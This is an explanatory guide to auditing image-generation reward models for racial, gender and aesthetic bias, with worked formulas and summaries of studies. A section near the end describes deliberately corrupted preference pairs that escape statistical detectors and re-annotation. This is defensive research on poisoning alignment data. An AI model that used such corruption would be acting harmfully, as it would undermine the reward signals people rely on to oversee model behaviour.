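The number of groups has to stay fixed, as the paper's own results show. The text describes seven groups, but the reported deviations go as low as −0.248, which is impossible with seven. The published figures add up to 100% only if an equal share is one fifth for three of the video models and one quarter for the fourth, apparently because the calculation left out groups that never appeared. This affects the comparison between VideoCrafter-2 and its reward-tuned version, T2V-Turbo. The share of White people barely changes, from 89.1% before tuning to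 88.8% after, but the reported deviation falls from 0.69 to 0.64.

Simpson's diversity index summarises the whole distribution in one number:

diversity = 1 − sum of the squared shares

This is the chance that two randomly chosen pictures show people from different groups. In the example it is 1 − (0.70² + 0.12² + 0.08² + 0.05² + 0.03² + 0.02²) = 0.485, and the maximum, with seven equal groups, is 0.857. The index doesn't show which group dominates. It would still be 0.485 if the White and Black shares were swapped, so an auditor should always report the shares with it. The index is also too low on average in small samples, by 10% of its true value with ten images.

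For sexualised images, Abdel Magid and colleagues use the skin-exposure ratio. Software labels each pixel of the person as body skin, face skin, clothes or hair, and then

skin exposure = body skin / (body skin + face skin + clothes + hair)

If a figure covers 100,000 pixels, of which 12,000 are body skin, 8,000 face, 70,000 clothes and 10,000 hair, the ratio of body skin to the whole figure is 0.12. If optimisation replaces 18,000 pixels of clothing with bare skin, the ratio rises to 0.30. The numerator excludes face skin because portraits would otherwise score high. An image of a swimmer scores high for good reason, so the change from the starting image to the optimised one, for the same prompt, is more informative than the level. However, a shift from a full-length view to a close-up can also change the ratio while the clothes stay the same.

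### How far to trust the classifiers

All the demographic measures require a person or a program to judge gender and race from a picture. Abdel Magid and colleagues used CLIP embeddings of portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects reported their own race and gender. They averaged the embeddings within each of eight groups (four races by two genders) and rescaled each average to length 1. They then gave each generated picture the label of the group whose average had the highest cosine similarity to the picture's embedding.

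This approach bases the labels on how real people describe themselves, but the embedding covers the whole picture, so clothes, setting and lighting can influence the result. The team also considered skin tone but rejected it because estimates were highly sensitive to lighting and shading and ignored features such as hair texture. Sensitivity to lighting is a particular problem here because optimisation often changes the lighting. Cho and colleagues, who preferred skin tone to race, estimated the illumination in each picture and corrected for it before matching faces to a ten-tone scale.

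Comparing images with averaged faces is also partly circular, because the classifier uses CLIP and so do PickScore, HPSv2 and the CLIP score. Raising one of these scores changes how a CLIP model represents the picture, and some of the change may come from details too small to see. If the representation moves towards the average White face, the classifier will record a change of race that a viewer would not notice. Abdel Magid and colleagues reduced this problem by classifying the images with a different version of CLIP, but they may not have removed it. Circularity is unlikely to explain their whole result, since ImageReward, which builds on BLIP, also turned many faces White, and the published examples show visible changes. But it makes the exact percentages less certain.

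Cai and colleagues use a vote instead. Three vision-language models (Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5) label 16 frames of each video, and majorities within and then across the models decide the label. The paper supports this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two labellers who agree on 95% of pictures when chance would give 50% have a kappa of 0.90. On 400 videos, Cai and colleagues report kappas of 0.91 for gender and 0.78 for ethnicity. The paper's wording describes these as agreement among the human annotators, not between the annotators and the vote. The vote matched the human majority on 99.0% of videos for gender but only 83.3% for ethnicity. The annotators were also checking whether each video showed the attribute in the prompt, which is easier than labelling the attribute with no hint.

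A vote among classifiers can also be circular if they come from the same model family as the reward being audited. HPSv3 builds on Qwen2-VL, and two of the three voters are Qwen models, which could outvote the third. The auditor should choose classifiers after completing the inventory, from model families that the rewards don't use.

A gender detector's headline accuracy can be a poor guide. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven detectors on 6,000 generated images labeled by two people. The annotators couldn't tell the gender in about 12% of the images, often because no face was visible or there was more than one person. The table gives four of the detectors and the team's own, CLIP-Enhance, which finds a single clear face before using CLIP to classify the gender.

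| Detector | Accuracy on men | Accuracy on women | Clear images kept | Unclear images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 97.5% | 90.2% | 100% | 0% |
| CLIP-Prob | 99.7% | 94.3% | 19.1% | 98.1% |
| MiVOLO | 98.8% | 81.4% | 98.9% | 15.0% |
| FairFace | 98.7% | 88.3% | 98.4% | 71.6% |
| CLIP-Enhance | 99.0% | 92.4% | 97.5% | 82.9% |

CLIP-Prob, which keeps only images that CLIP labels with high confidence, was the most accurate on the images it kept. But it discarded four fifths of the clear images and overstated one generator's bias by 27%. Every detector did worse on images of women.

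*Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports much higher accuracy for FairFace and CLIP, at 95–96% on race and over 99% on gender. It counted a label as correct if it matched the group requested in the prompt. Generators probably draw more typical faces when a prompt names a group, so this test may be easier than labelling pictures from neutral prompts. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) checked another classifier, DeepFace, on 50 images labelled by one author. DeepFace got 48 right, which is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 86% to over 99%.

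A steady classifier error does limited damage to an audit of drift, because it can shrink a real change but can't create a false one. With FairFace's accuracy in the table, a true share of 50% women reads as 45% and a true share of 40% reads as 36%, so a real drop of 10 points shows up as 8.7. A false change appears if the accuracy itself shifts. If optimisation gives pictures a style in which the classifier recognises only 78% of women instead of 88%, the measured share of women falls by 5 points although the true share is still 50%. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* argues that classifier error would have to be implausibly large to explain its biggest gaps. This is convincing for a gap that covers most of the distribution, but not for a drift of a few points. To check a drift that small, the auditor needs people to label a sample of images from before and after optimisation, without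 knowing which is which.

Nudity classifiers need the same check. Abdel Magid and colleagues used one from the image company Freepik that rates pictures neutral, low, medium or high, and they counted every rating except neutral as unsafe. They describe it as the most accurate public detector on generated images but don't test it on their own images. They acknowledge that such classifiers encode subjective judgments and may flag some bodies more than others. If this one flags women in ordinary sportswear more readily than men, part of any measured gender gap comes from the classifier.

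A more basic objection to assigning race and gender to synthetic people is that a generated person has no identity to get right or wrong. Wan and colleagues hold that race and ethnicity can never be inferred from an image, and note that human annotators and automated classifiers both have biases. Most studies also use only two genders, which leaves out non-binary people. Abdel Magid and colleagues accept that automatic labels risk reinforcing the idea that race is a fixed visual property, and describe their labels as perceived similarity. Perception is still worth measuring, because a viewer who sees only White doctors is responding to how the pictures look. This is a reason to take the reference labels from a varied group of people who can answer "unclear", and to use the classifier only to extend their judgments to more images.

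### How many images

Suppose the base model draws 50% men and the auditor wants to detect a rise to 60% after optimisation. With independent images in each arm, the standard formula is

images per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The value 1.96 sets a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. The result is 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 385 images per arm. Halving the change to 5 points roughly quadruples the number, to 1,562. Small samples leave many results undecided: *Newer Is Not Fairer* uses a margin of 9.8 points around 50%, which corresponds to 100 images, and 16 of its 80 combinations of occupation and model fall inside it.

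Pairing can sharply reduce the number of pictures needed. The auditor generates each picture twice from the same noise, once before and once after optimisation, and counts how many pairs change gender. Suppose 12% of pairs change from a woman to a man and 2% change the other way. The net shift is still 10 points, but the quantity in brackets falls from 0.49 to 0.14 − 0.01 = 0.13, and about 103 pairs are enough. The reduction depends on how often the same noise still gives a similar person, and it disappears if half the pairs change gender.

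Using many images per prompt has the opposite effect. Pictures from one prompt resemble one another: in the data of Lyu and colleagues, 32% of the combinations of prompt and generator produced only men. When the two arms use different prompts, the auditor has to multiply the number of images by

1 + (images per prompt − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the correlation between pictures from the same prompt. With 20 images per prompt and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 6.7 and the 385 images become about 2,580. Using the same prompts in both arms removes the differences between prompts from the comparison, but the size of the shift can still vary from prompt to prompt. An auditor who wants to generalise beyond a few occupations should add prompts before adding images. Each extra group, prompt or reward model tested separately is also another chance of a false alarm, so the plan should name the main comparison in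 advance.

### A scheme with a reference and a tolerance

Smith and colleagues distinguish target fairness, which measures the distance from an ideal, from threshold fairness, which also sets how much distance is acceptable. Most studies in their survey define only a target. Without a threshold, a study can count any reduction in a gap as success.

Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, set out a procedure with a threshold. The setting they audit is the guidance scale, a number that controls how strongly the prompt steers the image and that can also change who appears. The provider runs the generator and hands over the evidence: the intermediate steps of each image, with its prompt, guidance scale, random seed, sampler settings and model version. The auditor checks that the evidence follows the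 agreed specification, then estimates the share at each setting and compares it with a reference fixed in advance. The quantity that decides the verdict is the worst gap:

worst gap = largest value of |estimated share − reference| over all settings

With K settings and N images at each, the auditor adds and subtracts a margin of

√[ln(2K / α) / 2N]

where α is the accepted risk that the true gap lies outside the interval. If the whole interval lies within the tolerance, the evidence supports the claim of fairness. If the whole interval lies above it, the auditor reports a violation. Anything else is inconclusive.

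In the demonstration, Rahman and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 with and without StayFair, a change to the guidance that is meant to balance the groups. They used a reference of 0.5, a tolerance of 0.10 and an α of 0.10. With 1,000 samples at each of eight guidance scales, the margin is about 0.05.

| Prompt | Standard model | With StayFair |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 0.367 to 0.468: violation | 0.162 to 0.263: violation |
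| Librarian | 0.405 to 0.506: violation | 0.338 to 0.439: violation |
| Scientist | 0.068 to 0.168: inconclusive | 0.041 to 0.142: inconclusive |

StayFair reduced every gap, but no prompt passed, a result that reporting only the improvements would hide. The margin also determines how many images a prompt needs to pass. With eight settings, a prompt with a measured gap of zero needs at least 254 images per setting, and one with a measured gap of 0.05 needs about 1,015.

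To save computing time, the auditor drew the samples behind these verdicts from a small substitute model instead of the generator. The auditor trained it on the provider's evidence to predict how a gender score develops from noise to finished picture, and it took 0.26 seconds per sample instead of 5.04. On held-out seeds, its scores matched the generator's to within ordinary sampling variation in 18 of 24 combinations of prompt and guidance scale. Three of the six failures were for the scientist prompt, where the typical error reached 0.093, almost as large as the tolerance. The interval doesn't include this error because it covers only sampling error. The standard model's two violations would still hold with an error of that size, but the lawyer verdict with StayFair has a much smaller margin.

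The gender score is also the average probability that CLIP assigns to "masculine", which is not quite the same as the share of pictures that show men. An average of 0.5 could mean that half the pictures show men or that CLIP was unsure about all of them. The demonstration covers only three prompts on an old generator.

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), on which the scheme draws, calls this division of labour indirect verification and contrasts it with direct assessment, in which the auditor runs the tests. Indirect verification is more efficient for large audits, but direct assessment may guard better against rubber-stamping. Under indirect verification, for example, a provider could leave out seeds that gave unfavourable results. An auditor could counter this by drawing the seeds at random and regenerating some of the images, since the same model, settings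 and noise should produce the same image.

The procedure used by Rahman and colleagues should transfer to reward models, though they did not test any. The settings would be different reward strengths, such as several values of λ or N, or successive fine-tuning checkpoints. The reference would be the base model's share for the same prompt. Unlike 0.5, that share is an estimate, with a 95% margin of about 3 percentage points from 1,000 images, so the interval has to be calculated for the difference between the two shares.

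## Examining the ratings and the people who gave them

Before scoring any images, an auditor should look at the ratings that the reward model learned from: who gave them, what question those people answered, which images they saw and how the developer turned their votes into labels. This takes little effort when the data is public, and it shows which biases are worth testing for later.

### What the instructions ask for

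Pick-a-Pic instructed users to "Click the image you personally prefer," as quoted in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026). Someone who picks a portrait because the face is pretty has followed that instruction correctly. Users also wrote their own prompts, so nobody else knew what they had hoped to see.

For HPDv2, the dataset behind HPSv2, Wu and colleagues asked contractors to rank images by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal", taking into account image quality and match to the prompt. Under their written guidance, an image with more appeal and higher fidelity ranks first even if another fits the prompt better. The prompt carries more weight only when the images are about equally appealing. For the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head", the guide ranks a cat with elf ears instead of horns above a blurry,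 malformed one. A model trained on these rankings learns that a more appealing image can score higher than one that fits the prompt better.

ImageRewardDB, the dataset behind ImageReward, has the most detailed procedure. Xu and colleagues had annotators classify each prompt, then mark every image from 1 to 7 for overall quality, match to the prompt and fidelity. Annotators also ticked boxes for problems such as malformed bodies or content that demeans a protected group. They then ranked the images, and the software rejected any ranking that contradicted the marks. Beauty plays a smaller part here than in the other two datasets, but the description of the top fidelity mark includes "beautiful and coordinated pictures", so a rater could mark down a well-drawn plain face.

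| | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv2 | ImageRewardDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 4,375 users of a web app | 57 contractors, including 7 checkers | Contractors from an annotation company |
| Main criterion | Personal preference | Universal and personal aesthetic appeal | Prompt match, fidelity and harmlessness |
| If quality and prompt match conflict | The user decides | Quality usually wins | Fidelity and harmlessness usually win |
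| Source of prompts | The raters themselves | Rewritten user prompts and photo captions | Other users' prompts |
| Task in the training data | Choose one of two, or a tie | Rank four images | Rank four to nine images, ties allowed |

*Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) used stricter instructions, telling raters not to favour an image for being more common, realistic, aesthetically pleasing or prototypical unless the prompt required it. This suits a test of how well images match their prompts, but it would be too strict for a dataset meant to capture visual quality. An auditor should compare the instructions with the developer's definition of quality. The two conflict if, for example, the developer says that looks are irrelevant but raters are asked for their personal preference.

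### Who voted

Pick-a-Pic's voters came from social media channels such as Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. Kirstain and colleagues required a Gmail or Discord login and banned people who voted implausibly fast, but these checks don't establish voters' age, gender or country. The training set has an average of 133 examples per user, and the most active users have the most influence. Wu and colleagues found that prompts occurring more than 50 times make up only 4.7% of the distinct prompts but account for 34.9% of the examples. PickScore's training gives less weight to examples with common prompts, but it doesn't correct for prolific voters.

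The dataset keeps an anonymous identifier for each user. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) used these identifiers to fit personal reward models for the 631 users with the most votes. An auditor could use the identifiers to remove the heaviest voters, retrain PickScore, and see whether a bias shrinks.

Wu and colleagues report that their 57 contractors were 32 women and 25 men, that 50 were 35 or younger, and that none had special training in art appreciation. The contractors earned 20 to 25 yuan an hour and worked with machine translations of the prompts. Xu and colleagues also supplied machine translations into Chinese. Their guide mentions Chinese norms on nudity and allows nudity in art but not in pictures of real people. HPSv2 and ImageReward may therefore share some regional tastes, which would make each a weaker held-out check on the other.

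Screening narrows the range of tastes further. Xu and colleagues rejected applicants who disagreed too often with the researchers and the other annotators. They also built ImageReward's test set from the ratings of annotators who agreed more with the researchers, so the model's published accuracy of 65% measures agreement with a selected group. For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues had 20 professional artists judge 600 pairs, and candidates had to match the artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs. These tests remove careless raters but also attentive people with unusual taste. Wu and colleagues left more room for disagreement and sometimes hired people who scored poorly but could explain their choices.

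### Which images they saw, and how votes became labels

Votes can reveal a preference about perceived race only when the two images in a pair differ in perceived race. If nearly every picture of a doctor in the dataset shows a White-looking man, the votes contain little information about anyone else, and the reward model relies on what its CLIP or BLIP base model had already learned. An auditor should count perceived attributes in the losing images as well as the winning ones. When 80% of the winning doctors look male, this indicates a preference if 60% of the losing doctors look male, but not if 80% do. The same caution applies to Cai and colleagues' counts of the genders and ethnicities preferred in HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic.

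After each vote, Pick-a-Pic's app replaced the rejected image and kept the winner on screen. If a user chose the same young-looking face for ten rounds, the dataset contains ten wins for that face, although the user may have made only one real judgment about it. An auditor who treats those votes as independent will be too confident in any bias they appear to show.

The images also need a safety check. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024) reports child sexual abuse material in Pick-a-Pic, along with prompts that request it. An auditor should have a legal procedure in place before opening the data.

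Most training pairs in the three datasets have a label from only one person, and people often disagree. Two ImageRewardDB annotators agreed on 65.3% of pairs, and two of the researchers agreed on 71.2%. In the HPDv2 test set, where ten people ranked each group, agreement was 93.1% when the images came from generators of very different quality (Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE), but only 65.2% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0.

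Ma and colleagues collected 9 to 19 votes per pair for most of their data and trained only on pairs with more than 95% confidence. This reduces noise, but it can magnify a mild shared bias. Suppose 60% of people would choose the more attractive of two equally good portraits. With one vote per pair, the more attractive one wins 60% of the labels, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives a score gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. With a majority vote of 19 people, it wins 81% of the labels and the gap grows to 1.48. Dropping pairs with split votes widens the gap further. An auditor who can get the individual votes should keep them, because the merged label doesn't show how many people disagreed.

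### Scoring captions and art with the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor

*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) audits the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor by examining its scores on three collections of images, then using public documents to trace how its developer built it.

They compared images scoring above and below 6.5. LAION released its aesthetic dataset in several versions, from about 1.2 billion images scoring at least 4.5 down to about 625,000 scoring at least 6.5. Researchers often fine-tune generators on the strictest version, and some measure a generator's quality by the share of its images that score above 6.5. The threshold keeps roughly one image in 1,900, so the results describe only the very top of the scale. They don't directly show what Stable Diffusion V1 learned from, since its developers used a cut-off of 5.

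Taylor and colleagues measured which words went with high scores using pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI = log (share of captions containing the word in the 6.5+ subset / share in the whole dataset)

A PMI of zero means that a word is as common in the captions of the top images as in all captions. If 3% of the top captions and 2% of all captions contained a word, its PMI would be 0.41 with natural logarithms.

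Of the identity terms tested, those for women had the highest PMI, and they appeared in the captions of 15,706 top images. Captions that mention men or LGBTQ+ people were less common among the top images than in the whole dataset. Mentions of Hindus, Buddhists and Christians were over-represented, while mentions of Jews and Muslims were under-represented. Some counts were very small. Among the top images, 102 had captions with "gay", 20 with "lesbian", 9 with "transgender" and none with "non-binary".

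These figures show what a filter at 6.5 keeps in a training set, but they are weaker evidence of bias in the score itself. Captions leave out a lot, and Taylor and colleagues point out that people often don't mention that someone is White. The search pattern for "white" also matches white dresses and black-and-white photographs. Its PMI of −0.95 equals that for "Latino" and its variants, although the counts are 9,617 for "white" and 26 for "Latino". Images captioned with "woman" may also include more professional portraits. An auditor needs matched images to separate the effect of gender from that of photographic style.

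Taylor and colleagues next scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 got a score of 6.5 or higher, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. Hokusai and Hiroshige made 55 of the 177.

| Museum department | Median score | Images at 6.5 or above | Images scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 5.73 | 35 | 2,289 |
| Photographs | 5.40 | 15 | 6,685 |
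| Asian Art | 4.93 | 60 | 30,597 |
| The American Wing | 4.86 | 49 | 12,292 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 4.72 | 1 | 37,709 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 4.71 | 0 | 6,191 |
| Egyptian Art | 4.65 | 0 | 13,269 |
| Islamic Art | 4.56 | 0 | 13,054 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 4.29 | 0 | 30,011 |

They interpret this as an "imperial gaze" that judges art by Western taste. They acknowledge that the predictor may simply favour flat, figurative pictures over photographs of objects, and the table supports the second explanation quite strongly. Greek and Roman art, which is central to the Western tradition, has the lowest median of any department. European sculpture and decorative arts score almost the same as the art of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. A fairer test of cultural bias would compare paintings with paintings and vases with vases. Whatever the cause,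 a developer who filters by this score will lose nearly all the African and Islamic art.

The third collection, WikiArt, avoids much of this problem because it consists mainly of modern Western pictures. Among its 81,444 images, the median score was 5.97 for cityscapes, 5.90 for portraits, 5.87 for landscapes and 4.94 for abstract paintings. The predictor gave at least 6.5 to 208 of 214 pictures by Edouard Cortès and 168 of 170 by Antoine Blanchard, both painters of city scenes. Only one of Picasso's 762 pictures and none of Dalí's 479 scored that high. Cortès and Blanchard could account for up to 376 of the 539 top-scoring cityscapes, so the genre's lead at the top depends heavily on them. But the pattern across styles is much broader, with realism, romanticism and impressionism all scoring well above cubism and pop art. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor would be better described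 as a measure of photorealism.

They also connect the results for women to the "male gaze", the idea that Western art depicts women for a male viewer. The WikiArt scores don't fit this explanation very well, since only 3 of 1,923 nude paintings scored 6.5 or higher.

### Tracing how the predictor was made

For the tracing, the team used the announcement, the code and data repositories, a paper on one of the training sets, and an unlisted ten-minute video by Schuhmann, which they found through LAION's public Discord server. In the video, Schuhmann says the equal weighting of the datasets reflected "subjective taste".

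| | AVA | Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | LAION-Logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 255,530 | 146,372 | 26,730 |
| Content | Photographs | Generated images | Web images, chosen to cover text and logos |
| Raters | Members of a photography contest site | 294 AI enthusiasts | 18 AI enthusiasts |
| Average ratings per image | 210.1 | 1.2 | 1.48 |

In Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, the 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4% of the ratings. Each image counted once in training, however many people had rated it, so the two small groups had far more influence than their number of ratings suggests. The figures in the table imply that their 312 members gave about 0.4% of all the ratings but determined the labels of 40% of the images.

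The documents also show that the labels didn't all measure the same thing. The volunteers rated images on their own, while members of the contest site rated photographs as entries on a theme. Earlier research on the AVA data found that entries on negative themes such as fear received lower scores, so the predictor may have learned to give gloomy subjects lower scores. AVA's creators had also found that unconventional photographs divided voters. If half the voters love a picture and half dislike it, averaging their scores makes it look mediocre.

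An auditor can learn from scoring images that realistic pictures do well, but only the documents show that about 60% of the training images were contest photographs, that most of the other labels rest on a single vote, and that one person chose between versions by eye. The documents also suggest what to fix, such as the mix of datasets or the averaging.

The documents can't establish that any of these facts caused the biases. Taylor and colleagues are fairly careful about this, saying that the training data "may explain" the preference for photorealism. Their claims about the raters' culture are also indirect. The documentation for Simulacra Aesthetic Captions assumes that most participants lived in the United States and Europe, but nobody surveyed them, and the conclusion about the photographers rests partly on who had internet access between 2002 and 2012. CLIP is another possible source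 of the biases, because the predictor is only a small layer on top of CLIP's embeddings.

A direct test would be to train the same layer separately on each dataset and score the museum images again. If the preference for realism disappeared in the layers trained without the contest photographs, those photographs would be the likely cause. If it appeared with all three datasets, CLIP or some taste common to the raters would be a more plausible cause. The layer is small, so this experiment should take little compute, but the audit did not include it.

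### Attractive faces and judgments of quality

Mannering and colleagues tested one possible cause. They recruited 51 people through the survey platform Prolific and kept 47 after excluding those who gave incomplete responses or withdrew consent. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces. Participants believed that AI had generated all the faces, but two in each set were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Some participants ranked by "image fidelity/quality" and the rest by "aesthetic preference". Afterwards, all participants rated every face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

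The main analysis used only the two real photographs in each set, which the researchers assumed were about equal in fidelity because a camera had taken both. For each participant, they averaged the difference in attractiveness between the higher-ranked and the lower-ranked photograph. This difference was significantly above zero under both the fidelity wording (p = 0.0018) and the aesthetic wording (p = 0.0006), and it was larger under the aesthetic wording (p = 0.028). Trustworthiness was more weakly associated with rank, and familiarity was not significantly associated with it.

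The evidence that people rank attractive faces higher is fairly strong for such a small study, but the effect of the wording is much less certain. The test for that effect was one-sided, meaning it covered only a larger bias under the aesthetic wording, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.056. Participants who took longer tended to show less bias, but that result was not significant.

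The task order is a weakness because participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces. Someone who had just ranked a face first may have rated it as more attractive to be consistent. Ratings from a separate group would solve this.

Attractive celebrities may also have had better lighting, make-up and retouching in their portraits, and a participant who noticed this would be judging the photograph correctly. Mannering and colleagues checked that none of their real photographs had a blurry label in the dataset, but that rules out only large differences in quality. Celebrities are also more attractive than most people, so the size of the effect may differ for ordinary faces. Recognition is less of a worry, given the result for familiarity.

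Attractiveness may also affect ratings by making faces look more real. Mannering and colleagues cite an earlier study by Makowski and colleagues, in which people were more likely to judge attractive faces to be real. If a participant ranks a pretty face first for fidelity because it looks more real to them, they are answering honestly, and changing the wording won't remove the bias. Mannering and colleagues suggest that ImageRewardDB's emphasis on fidelity explains why ImageReward responded least to attractiveness among the human preference models they tested on edited faces. The experiment makes this more plausible, but ImageReward also differs from the others in its raters, images and architecture.

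### From individual votes to a leaderboard

To see how this bias could affect a ranking of generators, Mannering and colleagues fed the participants' choices into a simulated leaderboard. It used Elo ratings, which come from chess and rise or fall after each match. The difference between two ratings gives an expected win rate:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

One team consisted of real photographs and the other of generated faces. Both started with a rating of 1,500, and the researchers averaged the final ratings over 10,000 random orderings of the matches.

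| Faces selected | Average attractiveness, real / generated | Final rating, real / generated |
|---|---|---|
| Less attractive real, more attractive generated | 34.1 / 67.9 | 1438.1 / 1561.9 |
| More attractive real, less attractive generated | 63.5 / 53.7 | 1505.8 / 1494.2 |

In the first match-up, the generated faces led by about 124 points, equivalent to winning 67% of the time. In the second, the real faces led by about 12. A straight line through the two results puts the generated faces about 19 points ahead when attractiveness is equal, so roughly 105 of the 124 points are associated with attractiveness. This estimate is rough because it rests on only two results, but it suggests that participants didn't see the generated faces as worse. The simulation is therefore weak evidence that attractiveness can outweigh a visible difference in quality.

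As Mannering and colleagues say, their simulation shows a possible weakness in leaderboards but doesn't measure any real leaderboard. They selected faces to produce an attractiveness gap of 34 points, and two competing generators would probably differ by less. Their reported standard error of 0.6 points covers only the random order of the matches, and the uncertainty from having 47 participants is much larger. An operator could check a real leaderboard by measuring attractiveness in both images of each portrait match and recalculating the ratings from only the matches where the two images are about equally attractive.

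### Deliberately corrupted ratings

The checks so far assume that raters acted in good faith. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested whether an auditor could detect preference pairs that someone had deliberately corrupted but that still looked normal. They tried six statistical detectors, each with its threshold set to wrongly flag either 1% or 5% of clean pairs.

Four of the detectors flag unusual embeddings, either of the winning image or of the difference between the two images. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an item lies from the centre of the clean data, allowing for the data's spread. An isolation forest measures how easily random splits separate an item from the rest. The other two detectors use a reward model trained on clean data and flag pairs in which the winner scores unexpectedly low or barely beats the loser.

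| Detector | Corrupted pairs caught at 1% false alarms | At 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, winning image | 6.4% | 23.8% |
| Isolation forest, winning image | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance, difference between images | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Isolation forest, difference between images | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Reward of the winning image | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Reward gap between winner and loser | 1.1% | 4.5% |

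A detector that flagged pairs at random would catch 1% and 5% of the corrupt ones, so three of the six did no better than chance at the looser setting. If 1,000 pairs in a dataset of 100,000 were corrupt, the best detector would catch 238 of them and wrongly flag 4,950 clean pairs. Even this may be optimistic, because Duan and colleagues note that the corrupted and clean images came from different generators, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

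Asking people to vote again does little to expose corrupted pairs. In a blind check of 120 such pairs with three annotators each, the annotators chose the same winner as the corrupted label in 110 pairs and flagged only one pair as suspicious. Agreement between raters therefore doesn't show that a pair is safe.

The study covers one kind of corruption, which was designed to be hard to find. Simple vote fraud, such as one person voting from many accounts, may leave clearer traces in user identifiers and timing. For the harder cases, an auditor needs records of who supplied each image and vote, and has to test the finished reward model even if the data looks clean.

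## Scoring matched images that differ in one attribute

An auditor has to check a reward model's scores to find out whether it is biased, though ratings can suggest where bias is likely. The usual test compares scores within counterfactual image sets, which are groups of images that differ mainly in one attribute, such as perceived race. A consistent gap within these sets is evidence of reward bias.

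### From raw scores to a coefficient and a rank

The auditor first makes sets of matched images or chooses them from one of several public collections. To make a set, the auditor can use an image generator or editing program to produce versions of the same person in the same scene with a different perceived race or gender.

The auditor then chooses the prompts. Neutral prompts, such as "a photo of a doctor", resemble what users ask for. Loaded prompts, such as "a photo of a dishonest person", name a trait that a face can't show, and they help distinguish a general preference for one group from an association between that group and the trait.

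Suppose an auditor has three sets of four pictures and scores them all for "a photo of a doctor". The scores below are invented.

| | White man | White woman | Black man | Black woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 21.4 | 21.3 | 20.9 | 20.4 |
| Set 2 | 20.9 | 20.8 | 20.5 | 20.2 |
| Set 3 | 21.9 | 21.5 | 21.6 | 21.2 |
| Average score | 21.4 | 21.2 | 21.0 | 20.6 |
| Standardised average | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.90 |
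| Average rank in set | 1.00 | 2.33 | 2.67 | 4.00 |

To standardise the scores, the auditor subtracts the overall average (21.05) and divides by the standard deviation (0.50). This puts reward models with different scales on a common footing. The next step is a regression, here in the form that Abdel Magid and colleagues used:

score = β₀ + β₁ × race + β₂ × gender + β₃ × (race × gender) + error

Let race be 1 for the Black doctors and 0 for the White ones, and gender 1 for the women and 0 for the men. β₀ is the White men's average, 0.70. β₁ is −0.80, the gap between Black men and White men, and β₂ is −0.40, the gap between White women and White men. If the two gaps added up, Black women would average −0.50, but they average −0.90. The interaction β₃ is therefore −0.40. A test of race alone or gender alone would miss this extra penalty.

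With this coding, β₂ describes only the White doctors. Averaged over both races, women score 0.60 lower than men. The auditor can get that figure directly from the regression by coding each attribute as −½ and ½. A report should state the coding, because the same data can give a gender coefficient of −0.40 or −0.60.

To calculate ranks, the auditor orders the four pictures within each set by score and averages each group's position. White doctors have an average rank of 1.67 and Black doctors 3.33. Ranks show how consistent a preference is but not how large. In the first set, the White man scores 0.1 higher than the White woman and the Black man scores 0.5 higher than the Black woman, but both gaps count as one place.

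The regression should also account for which matched set each image belongs to. Set 3 scores higher than set 2 for everyone, perhaps because it has better lighting, and the plain regression treats this difference as noise. Adding a separate intercept for each set leaves β₁ at −0.80 but reduces its standard error from 0.81 to 0.23 and its p-value from about 0.35 to about 0.01. The equation published by Abdel Magid and colleagues has no such intercepts, so their tests may have missed some real gaps.

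### Race and gender in five reward models

Abdel Magid and colleagues scored images from three collections. CausalFace contains synthetic faces that vary in race, gender, age and pose. SocialCounterfactuals shows people in occupational settings, and PAIRS covers a range of professions and environments.

The prompts fall into four families, and most prompts take the form "A photo of a … person". Two families come from psychological theories of stereotypes. The Stereotype Content Model supplies words for warmth and competence, such as "honest" and "skilled". The ABC model adds words for agency, such as "powerful" and "meek", and for beliefs, such as "liberal" and "traditional". The third family is a list of descriptors from DALL-EVAL, and the fourth names occupations.

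| Reward model | Pattern by perceived race |
|---|---|
| HPS | White highest and Asian lowest, for both positive and negative prompts |
| ImageReward | White highest and Asian lowest, for both positive and negative prompts |
| VQAScore | White above Black for positive prompts, Black above White for negative prompts |
| CLIP | Smaller differences, with Black generally lowest |
| PickScore | Smaller differences |

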